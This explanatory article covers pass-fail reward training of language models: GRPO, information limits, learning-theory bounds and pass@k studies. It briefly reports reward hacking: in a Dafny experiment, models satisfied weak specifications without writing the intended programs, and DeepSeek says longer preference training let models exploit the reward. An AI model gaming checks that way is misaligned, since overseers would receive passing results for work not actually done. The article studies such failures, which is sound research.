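# Pass-fail rewards and richer feedback in the training of frontier language models

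## How a language model learns from pass-fail results

Pass-fail training improves a language model by letting it attempt tasks, checking each result with a program, and making the kinds of attempt that pass more likely. Researchers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Since late 2024, developers have used it to build reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a standard method for further training models that have already learned from text.

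The checking program returns only a pass or a fail, and only at the end, however much the model writes. Developers therefore also use richer signals, such as partial credit, grades for single steps, corrections from stronger models and human judgement. Researchers disagree about whether training needs this extra supervision or just goes faster with it, and much of the disagreement depends on exactly how a pass or a fail changes a model.

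### From predicting text to attempting tasks

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its parameters are the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. In pretraining, the first stage of its development, developers run the model over a large body of text and adjust these parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the reasoning model it later built from V3.

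Pretraining produces a model that continues text, which is different from answering a question. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with mentions of the governor of Florida and of John McCain, and with fragments of calendar data, much as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a further-trained version of the same Llama model, answered in two sentences and stopped.

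The further training is called post-training, and reinforcement learning is one part of it. The base model is the model before a given stage of reinforcement learning. It may be the raw pretrained model or one that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers.

To write a response, the model draws a token at random according to its probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. Because the draws are random, the same question can produce different responses. Each complete response is called an attempt, or a "rollout" in the technical literature. When a task involves taking actions, such as fixing a bug in a large program, the attempt is the whole sequence of commands and edits. The model's pass rate on a task is the probability that a single attempt passes.

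### The verifier and the reward

A verifier is a program that checks an attempt automatically. Lambert gives two examples in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*. In the first, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20. It writes its working and puts the final answer in a box, a typesetting convention that lets a simple text search find it, and the verifier checks whether the box contains 77. In the second, the model is asked for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers. The verifier runs the model's code on the inputs 0, 1 and 10, and passes it only if the outputs are 0, 1 and 55.

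In the coding case there is no single right answer, since many different programs would pass. Lambert recounts that this is why the group that coined the term RLVR dropped its first idea for a name, which referred to "ground truth" rewards. A task needs a reliable way to check answers, but this does not have to be a stored solution.

The pass-fail reward turns the verifier's result into a number. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) defines it formally, treating every token as an action. Each token earns a reward of 0 except the one that ends the text, which earns 1 if the text contains a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A model's expected reward on a task therefore equals its pass rate, so a model that averages 0.25 on a problem solves it a quarter of the time. As long as the verifier is right, raising the reward is the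 same as raising accuracy on the training tasks.

### Making successful attempts more likely

A reward of 1 or 0 does not by itself indicate how to change billions of parameters. Policy-gradient methods supply the missing link ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the actions, here the model). The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens: three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make an attempt with probability 0.36. For each token, one can calculate the direction in which to nudge the parameters so that this token becomes more likely in its place. The method nudges along that direction for every token in the attempt, by an amount proportional to the attempt's reward:

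change in parameters ∝ average over attempts of [ reward × sum over tokens of ∇ log(probability of the token) ]

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase. Over many attempts, these small adjustments to the model raise the expected reward. Ronald Williams published a version of this method for neural networks in 1992, and papers on language-model training still cite his article, including *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026).

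Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DeepSeekMath* that a family of training methods fits this form. The methods differ in where the text comes from and in the number that multiplies each token's nudge. Fine-tuning on example answers multiplies every nudge by 1, so the model imitates whatever the examples contain. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself, and the multiplier depends on how well the attempt went.

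The raw reward works poorly as a multiplier because failures, which score 0, have no effect, and a success on an easy problem counts as much as one on a hard problem. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the model's usual score on that task, and call the result the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual method in earlier work on language models, trains a second network to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the drawbacks: the second network is usually about as large as the model itself, and it has to predict the final result from partial reasoning that the model may later revise.

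### GRPO, with a worked example

Shao and colleagues introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need the second network because it takes the baseline from other attempts at the same task. With a verifier, one round goes as follows.

1. Pick a task and draw a group of attempts from the current model.
2. Run the verifier on each attempt and record its reward, 1 or 0.
3. Compute the mean and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.
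4. Give each attempt an advantage: its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation.
5. Attach that advantage to every token of the attempt and update the parameters. As *DRACO* (2026) puts the effect, a positive advantage makes a token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it alone.
6. Go back to the start with the updated model.

Two mechanisms limit how much the updates change the model. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a probability further once it has changed by more than a set ratio since the model produced the attempt, and a penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

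Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for each correct attempt and 0.0625 for each wrong one. These average 0.1875 over the eight attempts, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433.

| Attempts | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
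| 2 correct | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 6 wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The upward and downward pushes balance, since two times 1.73 equals six times 0.58 apart from rounding. The rarer an outcome is in the group, the larger its advantage, whether positive or negative. If only one of the eight attempts had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65 and each failure's −0.38. With seven correct, each correct attempt would get +0.38 and the lone failure −2.65. The scale of the reward has no effect, so a reward of 10 for a pass instead of 1 would give the same advantages. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Plyusov and colleagues note that such a group provides no learning signal.

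In DeepSeek's run, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step. Over 10,400 steps, that came to about 5.3 million attempts. Each attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later in the run up to 65,536, but it was still scored with a single number.

### One number for every token

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage when the only reward comes at the end and is not discounted for delay. The advantage therefore reflects the result of the whole attempt and does not distinguish good tokens from bad ones within it. This is an example of the credit-assignment problem, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as the question of which actions caused the result.

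One of the six wrong attempts in the example might set up the right equation, work through a page of algebra correctly, and then drop a minus sign in the last line. The correct steps would get −0.58, the same as the mistake. If one of the two correct attempts began with a wild guess that the model later abandoned, the guess would get +1.73. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) likewise criticises GRPO for reinforcing or penalising useful derivations, repeated checks and dead ends together.

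The method still teaches the model something about individual steps, because good steps turn up more often in attempts that succeed, and the errors partly cancel. If the right equation appears in both correct attempts and in three of the wrong ones, its pushes add up to 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about +1.73, so it becomes more likely. (The sum is a simplification, because the same step rarely occurs in exactly the same context twice.) But if, by chance, the equation appears only in two of the wrong attempts, it becomes less likely. Uniform credit therefore relies on averaging over many attempts, some of which must succeed.

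How much good work gets penalised depends on where attempts go wrong. *InT* (2026), a paper on having models find and correct their own errors, found that more than 60% of first mistakes in failed attempts came after the 50th step. It also cites earlier work in which failed attempts ran 10,000 to 15,000 tokens longer than successful ones. A typical failure in this setting therefore contains many sound steps before the first error, and a negative advantage penalises the whole attempt without indicating what the model should have written instead.

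### From human preferences to verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning first became routine in language-model training as a way to learn from human preferences, and ChatGPT made that approach famous. In the basic pipeline Lambert describes, developers train a model to follow instructions, collect people's choices between responses, use those choices to train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, and then optimise the language model to produce responses that the reward model rates highly.

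A smaller body of research instead trained models on whether their answers were correct. Lambert cites STaR (2022), TRICE (2023) and the later VinePPO, which used pass-fail rewards on school and competition mathematics. According to him, these early efforts either were smaller in scale than later work or made models better at mathematics or code but less capable in general.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Tülu 3*. They kept the objective of preference training but replaced the reward model with a verification function that gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They used PPO, not GRPO, and about 30,000 tasks: school mathematics, competition mathematics, and instructions with constraints that a program can check. The gains were modest. The smaller of their main models, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K,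 a set of school mathematics problems, while its average over all tests rose from 64.4 to 64.8. In a side experiment, adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's produced noisier results than using the verifier alone.

DeepSeek-R1 showed how much a model could learn from the same signal. OpenAI had released o1 some months earlier, in September 2024, but DeepSeek published its training method. The clearest evidence comes from R1-Zero, an experimental version trained by GRPO directly from the pretrained model, without first learning from example answers. Fixed rules determined the reward. One part was for correctness, checked by matching an answer or running code against tests. Another part, of equal weight, was for putting the reasoning and the answer between the prescribed markers. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, the share of problems that R1-Zero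 solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses also grew longer, and it went back over its own steps more often, although nobody had given it examples of doing so.

Two facts limit what one can infer from R1-Zero's results. The pretrained model already solved about one AIME problem in six, so there were successes to reinforce. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes part of the improvement to the large amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining text, which let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. R1-Zero also mixed English with Chinese, was hard to read, and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added example answers, further fine-tuning, and a second round of reinforcement learning that included reward models for helpfulness and safety. The survey *Reinforcement Learning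 for LLM Post-Training* (2024) interprets the order as deliberate, with rule-based rewards used first to establish the reasoning and preference rewards added only once it was secure. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps because it had found that using them for longer could lead the model to exploit the reward.

This episode explains much of the appeal of pass-fail rewards. A learned reward model has errors, and a model in training will find responses that score well because of them. An answer key is harder to exploit. It also gives the same answer the same mark every time, and no person has to read the millions of attempts. DeepSeek said it kept learned graders, whether of results or of steps, out of the reasoning tasks because of the risk of exploitation and the resources needed for retraining. But even with pass-fail rewards, the company did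 little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long.

### Where the signal runs out

GRPO needs at least one attempt in a group to pass, but on the hardest tasks, where developers would most like to see progress, all of them may fail. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) describes a case from simulated household tasks in which all eight attempts failed and the reward distinguished their steps only by whether they were valid actions. Across all such groups at the start of training, about a fifth of the steps took the model somewhere new or had it open or handle an object. When a separate model ranked all the steps by their contribution, that fifth made up nearly all of the top tenth. The ranking is that model's estimate, but it suggests that failed attempts contain information that a pass-fail reward discards.

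A long attempt also gets only one pass-fail result, even when some attempts in the group succeed. Shao and colleagues suspected in 2024 that a reward at the end might be neither sufficient nor efficient for complex mathematics, so they tried grading each step. A year later, the same company trained R1-Zero with end rewards alone and got the results above. Whether end rewards are enough is still disputed, and the question matters more as attempts grow from a page of algebra to hours of work with tools.

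Many tasks have no verifier. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness is difficult to determine, and it says a dependable reward for writing is hard to build. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost, where a grader must weigh clarity, completeness and helpfulness without an answer key. People or other models have to judge such work. An "AI tutor" at xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is a human employee who writes, grades and corrects training data, while a "teacher model" is a model that supplies grades, corrections or hints to the model in training.

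## Calculations of how much a pass-fail result can teach

A model trained with GRPO learns from a task only when some attempts in the group pass and others fail. How often that happens depends on the pass rate, p, and on the number of attempts in the group, K. All K attempts pass with probability p^K, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K. What remains is the chance of a mixed, or informative, group:

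chance of an informative group = 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

The chance that a group of eight attempts includes at least one pass and one fail is 99% when the model solves the task half the time, 7.7% when its pass rate is 1%, and 0.8% when its pass rate is 0.1%.

| Pass rate | Groups of 8 that are informative | Groups of 64 that are informative | Attempts needed per informative group of 8 | Most information in one result |
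|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | 8 | 1 bit |
| 10% | 57.0% | 99.9% | 14 | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% | 104 | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | about 1,000 | 0.01 bits |

The formula is symmetrical, so a task the model solves 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 1% of the time. That matters to developers who want to turn a fairly reliable model into a very reliable one.

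If every question in DeepSeek's run had had a pass rate of 0.1%, only about two in five steps would have included at least one informative group among their 32 groups of 16 answers.

When pass rates vary across tasks, the average pass rate overstates how many groups are informative. Suppose the average is 1% because the model solves one task in fifty half the time and never solves the rest. Then about 2% of groups of eight are informative, rather than the 7.7% expected if every task had a 1% pass rate, and all of them come from tasks the model already solves half the time.

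### Larger groups and discarded groups

Making more attempts at each task raises the chance that a group of attempts includes a success. For an even chance of at least one, a group needs 69 attempts at a pass rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. The chance that a group of K attempts is informative is roughly K times the pass rate p when that product is small, so doubling the group doubles both the chance and the compute. However developers divide up the attempts, they need an average of 1/p per success.

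A larger group is more likely to include a rare success alongside failures on the same task, and it estimates the baseline more accurately. The lone success in a group of K gets an advantage of √(K − 1), which rises from 2.65 in a group of eight to 22.6 in a group of 512. Training then reinforces only that attempt, including any lucky guess or pointless detour in it.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, uses a different remedy called dynamic sampling. The training program discards groups in which all attempts passed or all failed, and keeps drawing new groups until it has a full batch of mixed ones. This loses no reward signal, because every attempt in the discarded groups had an advantage of zero. Each update then uses the same number of informative groups, which makes the updates less erratic.

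They still pay for the attempts they discard. At a pass rate of 1%, the model has to produce about 13 groups of eight for each one that counts, and at 0.1% about 125. If an attempt runs to 10,000 tokens, one informative group at 0.1% costs ten million tokens. Dynamic sampling also changes which tasks the model learns from. If half the tasks have a pass rate of 50% and the other half 0.1%, the hard half supplies less than 1% of the groups that survive. The batch is full, but the hardest tasks are almost absent from it. (Developers can also order tasks by difficulty, which the next section takes up.)

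### The information in one result

Information theory gives a second way to measure the problem. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one answer is much likelier, hearing it is less of a surprise and carries less information. The average for a result with pass rate p is the binary entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The average information from a pass-fail result peaks at 1 bit when the pass rate p is 0.5 and falls to about 0.08 bits when it is 1%. The formula has one term for passes and one for failures. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a pass carries about 10 bits but occurs only once in a thousand attempts on average, while each failure carries about 0.0014 bits.

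A longer attempt doesn't increase how much a pass-fail result can teach, even though the update it produces contains a separate number for each of billions of parameters. The model wrote the attempt itself, so only the result comes from outside. Combining that result with text the model already knew how to produce can't add information about the right answer beyond the result itself. The argument is less strict for an agent that runs programs or reads web pages, because its attempts also contain text from outside, but the reward still adds no more information than the result.

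Several attempts at one task can also produce the same answer. Suppose a problem has a single right answer and eight attempts produce three different answers. Either one of the three is right or none is, so the pass-fail results for the whole group have four possible outcomes and carry at most 2 bits.

### The comparison with pretraining

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, used this kind of reasoning to compare pass-fail training with pretraining in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the model gets a correction for every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 or 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so the model can learn at most that much from each token. Once the model has learned how common each token is, only about 11 bits per token are left to learn. Once it can also use the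 context, Ord estimates that about 3 bits are left for most of pretraining. He checks this against rough figures for GPT-4. A trillion parameters can store about 30 trillion bits, and the model trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token. Ord is a little surprised that the two figures agree so well.

For pass-fail training, he divides one bit by the length of an attempt. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and about 23,000 in the May 2025 version. When attempts are longer than 10,000 tokens, the model gets less than 0.0001 bits per token, which is less than one thirty-thousandth of the pretraining figure.

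Ord's larger ratio concerns agents. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens of input and output per task. With that budget, o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that such an attempt involves about a million output tokens, so a pass-fail result gives less than one bit per million tokens. Because the token count is a guess, the result is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

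Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn far less in either kind of training. Partial credit could raise the limit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. The bits also differ in value. Whether an attempt solved the task is nearly always relevant to that task, while much internet text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is worth little. He concedes that his argument may be much weaker than it first appears. Still, he expects the shortage of information to make models' abilities less broad. Pretraining taught models about thousands of subjects that nobody had singled out, whereas reinforcement learning may produce deep skill only in the areas that developers choose to train.

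The comparison depends on the pass rate as well as attempt length, because the pass rate affects how much information each result carries. At a pass rate of p, an example that shows the model the right answer carries log₂(1/p) bits. When the pass rate is 0.1%, the example carries about 10 bits and a pass-fail result carries 0.011 bits. Above 50%, the pass-fail result carries more than the example, so on a linear scale of pass rates, pass-fail training seems to do better over half the range.

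However, pass rates tend to improve by multiples during training. If going from one success in 100,000 to one in 10,000 takes about as much computation as going from one in 1,000 to one in 100, a logarithmic scale is the right one. Going from one in 100,000 to certainty takes five tenfold increases, and the stretch above 50% makes up only 6% of that distance. A model would then spend most of its training at pass rates where each result provides very little information. The assumption that each tenfold increase takes about the same computation comes from how pretraining scales, and it may not hold for reinforcement learning.

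The comparison also leaves out where the right answer comes from. If developers find it by sampling the model, they need about 1/p attempts, and the information per attempt falls below one bit. The example has an advantage only when a person or a stronger model can supply it.

If information were the main constraint, extra computation for reinforcement learning should improve performance only slowly. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord checked this against OpenAI's published charts. Using 100 times as much computation while answering raised a model's AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord notes that this poor scaling fits his information argument.

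The support is weak, though. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the estimate depends on slopes read from a few data points, and that better algorithms can change the slope. It cites a much smaller experiment in which an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from the same proportional increase in computation. If the algorithm can make that much difference with the same kind of reward, the slope reflects more than the information in the reward.

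### Few bits, but about the right thing

Anyone who judges pass-fail training by how much information it supplies has to explain why it works as well as it does. R1-Zero made large gains on AIME from 5.3 million attempts, which yielded at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, or roughly two-thirds of a megabyte. The format reward could at most double that. By comparison, pretraining supplied the underlying model with about 44 trillion bits, on Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token.

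The main reply to the bit-counting argument accepts the count but holds that pass-fail training succeeds because its bits are about the task. Pretraining adjusts the model to predict every token in every kind of text. The ability to solve mathematics problems is a by-product, and the adjustments that would improve it compete with a vast number of others, concerning names, style, spelling and gossip. Most of that information is noise for the task. A pass-fail result concerns only whether the attempt succeeded, which is what developers want to know. The updates from many attempts therefore add up in one direction, and a few of them can improve a skill that pretraining taught only imprecisely.

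This would explain why reinforcement learning works quickly on strong base models and why its gains are uneven. A model that already has the parts of a skill needs only a small change in how it uses them, whereas learning a language from scratch takes far more information than pass-fail results could deliver in any reasonable time. The reply is close to Ord's own caveat that some bits are worth more than others, and it leads to a similar prediction, that models will improve deeply where the reward applies and little elsewhere.

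Supporters of the reply also point to fine-tuning on a model's own successful attempts, which they report does worse than reinforcement learning even though it gives the model a target at every token. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because fine-tuning of this kind doesn't give the model more outside information than reinforcement learning does. The model wrote the attempts itself, so the only outside information in them is the pass-fail result used to select them, and the method discards the failures.

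More generally, the reply is an after-the-fact explanation of why training succeeded. Testing it would require measuring how much of a pretraining update helps with a given task and how much is noise, and the reply includes no such measurement.

The two sides agree that low pass rates are a problem, because a model that always fails gets no information from pass-fail results, however well aimed that information would be. Developers therefore often add a stage called mid-training before reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model learns to predict text that resembles the tasks to come, such as worked solutions or records of agents using tools. Mid-training uses the dense signal of next-token prediction to raise the pass rate enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

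### When an end result is as good as step grades

Bits measure how much a result could convey. Learning theorists have studied the more practical question of how many more attempts a learner needs if it gets only the end result and not a grade for each step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compared two learners that study the same fixed collection of attempts. One gets a reward for every step (process supervision), and the other gets only the total (outcome supervision). They proved that the second learner's disadvantage is at most polynomial in the number of steps, H. For example, it may need H or H³ times as many attempts, but not 2^H times as many.

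Their method looks for a set of step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, fills in the missing grades with these estimates, and then applies any algorithm designed for step grades. The error in judging how good a new policy is has an upper limit of the order of

H^(3/2) × √( C × log(R/δ) / n )

Here n is the number of recorded attempts, R is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The coverage coefficient, C, is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action to how often the recorded attempts took it in the same situation.

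Totals can reveal step rewards because different attempts pass through the same situations. If the estimated step rewards leading to a situation that many attempts reach were badly wrong, the size of the error would usually differ between routes, and the estimates would not add up to some of the totals.

The proof relies on three assumptions: the result is a sum of step rewards, the true reward function is among the candidates, and C is moderate. Language models satisfy the first only trivially. One can treat a pass as a sum in which every token earns 0 except the last, which earns 1, but then the step rewards add no information beyond the result.

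Coverage is a more serious problem. A language model's state at any moment is the whole text so far, so once two attempts differ by a single token, they never reach the same state again. C then becomes essentially a comparison of whole attempts, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge in discussing token-level training.

A low pass rate p makes C large. A policy that always passes gives its successful attempts a total probability of 1, while the current model gives those same attempts a total probability of at most p. At least one of them must therefore be at least 1/p times as likely under the policy that always passes, so C is at least 1/p. For a fixed error limit, the number of attempts the guarantee requires grows in proportion to C. At a pass rate of 0.1%, that number is at least a thousand times what it would be with perfect coverage, and at a pass rate of zero there is no guarantee.

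The theorem still holds in such cases, but it implies only that grading the model's own steps would have the same difficulty. It doesn't apply when a teacher shows the model steps it would almost never have written itself.

The assumption that the result is a sum of per-step rewards also matters. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found that when this assumption holds, a learner that sees only the total for each H-step attempt needs more data by a factor of H, and no algorithm can avoid this. But when an attempt passes only if every step succeeds, a learner may need on the order of 2^H attempts, even if the recorded data cover every individual step well.

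Pass-fail results can teach very little even when attempts often get each individual step right. Suppose a combination lock has 20 steps, each with one right and one wrong choice, and every attempt chooses at random. Each right choice appears in half the attempts, but only about one attempt in a million passes, and a failure doesn't show which steps were wrong. If each step were graded, a single attempt would reveal the whole combination.

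A proof or a long calculation is somewhat like the lock, since one error can ruin it. But a trained model doesn't choose at random. If it gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time, it completes all of them in 37% of attempts. At 90% per step, it does so in about 0.003%. The number of steps therefore matters less than how reliable the model already is at each. Reasoning models can also notice a mistake and go back, so the comparison with the lock is too strict for them.

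Both results concern a fixed set of attempts, while GRPO collects new ones as the model changes. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied that case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* and found that end results are worse than step rewards by only about a factor of H, provided that a single spread of data could cover everything the candidate policies might do. When the situations are whole texts, that spread may have to be enormous. They also showed that end results can be inadequate even for short tasks. They constructed two-step tasks in which the number of attempts needed grows with the square of d, the number of features that determine the reward, when step rewards are available, but exponentially in d with end results alone.

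### What the base model has to contain

At the start of training, the number of attempts needed for a first success depends on how likely the base model is to produce one. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, turned this into a lower limit for a wide class of algorithms. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, across responses, of the probability under the best policy to the probability under the base model. This is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the base model before a good one turns up by chance.

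Their analysis counts the responses the model generates separately from those that somebody checks. The number of checks can stay modest even when coverage is poor. One of their algorithms draws many responses from the base model but sends a response for checking only if it differs enough from those already checked. But unless an algorithm checks a large share of all possible responses, the number of responses it must generate grows with the coverage coefficient, up to a cap set by how strongly training penalises departures from the base model.

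For mathematics and short programs, generating an answer takes much more compute than checking it, so the limit applies to the larger share of the compute. If the penalty is weak enough that the best policy passes nearly always, the coefficient is at least about 1/p, by the same reasoning as before. At a pass rate of one in a million and 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model must generate ten billion tokens on average for each success.

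How far this applies to real training depends on two assumptions in the proof: that training can only reweight the base model's responses, and that it does so according to a linear score. This setup resembles training only the last layer of a network. Foster and colleagues offer it as a starting point and cite some evidence that further training of large models behaves similarly.

The worst case also involves a single task with one hidden good response. A developer trains on thousands of tasks at once, and practice on easier ones may raise the pass rate on a hard one before the model has ever solved it. The lower limit doesn't rule that out, and experiments would have to show whether it happens.

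The same paper describes another way to avoid the limit. Under further assumptions, the performance of an algorithm that can restart from partly finished responses depends on how well the base model covers each next token, rather than whole responses. In the 20-step lock, the coefficient is about a million for whole responses and 2 for a single step. This gives a theoretical reason to expect a large benefit from feedback or starting points partway through an attempt, at least when the model can take each step but rarely completes the whole sequence.

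### What a ceiling leaves open

All these quantities depend on how often attempts pass, not on why they pass. For example, in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose checker tries to prove that the code meets a written specification. In the first experiments, the average reward from the checker rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. The low starting average evidently did not prevent the models from starting to learn, as one would expect if some tasks were much easier than others.

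But some of the tasks were easy because their specifications were too weak, and the models had learned to satisfy them without writing the intended program. Tan removed the faulty tasks and let the models revise their work after reading the checker's messages, and the pass rate then rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. In the first run, a program that exploited a weak specification had earned the same reward as a correct one, and at the same pass rate the reward carried as many bits of information.

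## Tests of whether pass-fail training creates new abilities

Pass-fail training can only reinforce attempts that the model makes, so researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or brings out ones that the base model already had. They usually test this by giving the trained model and its base model many attempts at each problem and comparing their pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the trained model does much better with one attempt, but the base model solves just as many problems when both get 256 attempts, training may only have increased how often the model produces solutions that the base model could already find.

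For a single problem with pass rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If training raises the pass rate on a problem from 2% to 60%, the trained model is thirty times as likely to solve it in one attempt. With 256 attempts, the base model solves it at least once 99.4% of the time, and the trained model practically always does.

With enough attempts, the base model's average score over several problems can even overtake the trained model's. For example, a base model might solve each of two test problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second, so its average score with one attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 128 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model still solves only one.

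The result always depends on k, the number of attempts allowed. A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution. Here, a base model "can" solve a problem if it does so within a feasible number of attempts, which ranges from 128 to 16,384 in the studies below.

### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied the test to open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They used six sets of mathematics problems, three of programming problems and two with images, and raised k as high as 1,024 on some of them. In all three areas, the trained model led at small k, but the base model improved faster as k grew and overtook it, typically after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva,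 a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, the largest base model was ahead by about 9% at k = 128.

The group also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and measured its progress on problems it had not seen.

| GRPO steps | Unseen olympiad problems, 1 attempt | Unseen olympiad problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
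|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

With 256 attempts per problem, training had clearly lowered the share of problems solved by step 450, but not by step 150. At step 150, all six training methods were slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and three were level with it or marginally ahead on the unseen olympiad problems. These results support a gradual narrowing more than the claim that the base model always wins when given many attempts.

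Lists of the individual problems solved support the same conclusion. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed and missed four that the base model had solved. Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. On the only two problems they checked, the solutions were of the kind the base model already tended to write.

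A model fine-tuned on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues inferred that a stronger teacher can add reasoning patterns that pass-fail training does not. This also fits the information counts, since a full worked solution gives the student much more information than a pass or a fail.

They concluded that current pass-fail training produces no fundamentally new reasoning and that the base model sets the upper limit on what the trained model can do. They left open whether training on a larger scale could eventually overtake the base model. Below the base model's limit, they found a lot of room for improvement. In their own runs, the trained models scored more than 40 percentage points lower with one attempt than the base model did with 256.

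### Longer training, with gains and losses

ProRL, a 2025 paper on prolonged training, objected that most such studies stop after a few hundred steps and stay within one subject, before the model has had time to explore. Its method uses GRPO with several additions that keep the model's responses varied over a long run, including dynamic sampling and periodic resets of the reference copy that limits how far the model may drift. The paper reported new reasoning patterns and concluded that long training does extend what a model can do.

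*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ProRL's models and several others with their starting models, question by question. A question counts as a gain if only the trained model ever solved it, and as a loss if only the starting model did. This shows changes that an average can hide. In one comparison on a reasoning test, each model solved 12 questions, but only 10 of them were the same.

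| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 reasoning plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceeded gains for every model, although both were small compared with the number of questions that the two versions could solve. Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If both versions solve a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, and each gets that many attempts, the question has a 23% chance of counting as a gain and a 23% chance of counting as a loss. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it does not explain a ratio of 175 losses to 48 gains.

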